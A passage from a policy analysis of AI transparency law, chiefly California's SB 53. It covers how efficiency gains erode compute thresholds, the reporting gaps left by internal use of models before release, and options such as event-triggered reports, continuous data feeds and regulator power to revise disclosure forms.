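In the middle column, the law still covers the company, but most of it does not apply to the company's best model. Anthropic may well be in this position with some of its models, since the disclosure does not rule out that the largest exceeds 10^26. Anthropic already publishes safety documents when it releases models, but SB 53 would not require one for a model below the threshold.

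Because the law also counts later training, a company that retrains an old model above the threshold cannot reset the count of operations to zero. But a smaller model trained from scratch on text generated by a larger one is probably outside the law, because the definition does not mention the larger model's operations.

Better training methods make this problem grow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take, t years later:

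operations needed = 10^26 / 6^t

By January 2027, when California's first recommendation on the definitions is due, the same ability would take about 10^25 operations. Only the Legislature can then change the threshold, and a law passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028. By then the same ability would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fiftieth of the original threshold. The sixfold rate is a rough estimate, and companies may spend the savings on training larger models, which would keep some of them above 10^26.

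Researchers had mostly worried that thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. But a threshold may cover dozens of unremarkable models from inefficient developers and also miss a better one from an efficient developer. Raising or lowering it would then fix one problem and worsen the other.

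### Models in use before anyone reports on them

A model can affect AI development well before its release. Anthropic's model from August was still unreleased on 5 December, according to 机器之心. By then it had existed for about four months without the release that would trigger a model report in California or the EU.

The summaries of risk from internal use that California requires could fill some of this gap, but they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they will not be public. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

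Internal use before release adds to every later delay. Suppose staff start using a model four months before its release, and the release comes just after a yearly assessment has stopped collecting data. The next assessment will stop collecting data 12 months later and come out three months after that. Readers will then learn about the model 19 months after the company began using it, by which time the measured ability would have grown by a factor of 6.6 to 27. If staff used the model for AI research, it may have helped build several successors by then.

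### Ways to shorten the delays

Governments could require a report whenever a particular event occurs. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shows how quickly a report can follow an event. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. A company could report on its own model just as quickly. The best trigger would be the first substantial internal use, since waiting for release can delay the report by months.

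Faster reporting leaves less time for checking. The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and dealt only with hacking, and a quick notice from a company would need a fuller report later, as Anthropic's corrections in September showed. The trigger for a notice also has to exclude minor updates, or regulators will get more notices than they can review. If five developers each finished one important model a month, and each model took an evaluation team a week and a half to test, the work would already occupy nearly two full-time teams.

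A continuous feed could cut the delay to days for figures that a company already records, such as how it divides its computing power. The Panel recommends something similar for released systems, combining anonymised usage data with incident reports, but notes that no common standard exists for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Errors would also reach readers faster, so a feed would need visible corrections and regular audits. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could carry out these audits.

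The larger drawback of publishing live data on computing power is the loss of secrecy, since competitors could infer from a sudden change in use that a major training run had begun. Companies would probably resist, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Regulators could instead see the figures at once and the public six months later. If competitors do catch up within about four months, the figures would have lost much of their commercial value by then, although details of a training method might stay valuable for longer.

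Capability would be a better basis for legal thresholds than computing power, because it is closer to what makes a model dangerous. But tests also become outdated. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, so they combined many tests into a single scale that can outlast any one of them. A company also cannot know a model's capabilities until it has trained it, but it can plan the number of operations in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended updating the thresholds and adding other measures. A regulator could use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the results to decide which need full reports, but many harmless models would also have to be tested.

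All these rules will need revision, and someone must have the power to revise them without waiting for a new law. The European Commission already has some of this power, because it can apply the EU's strictest duties to individual models below the threshold. Voluntary systems aren't necessarily quicker to revise, since the OECD took 15 months to replace the first version of its questionnaire. Giving regulators more freedom also has drawbacks, because companies may not have kept the data needed to answer a new question, and answers from different years become hard to compare.

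A form could keep its core questions unchanged for several years and let the regulator replace the rest every quarter. California could then ask each company how many operations it used to train its most capable model, released or not, without waiting for the Legislature to change the threshold.
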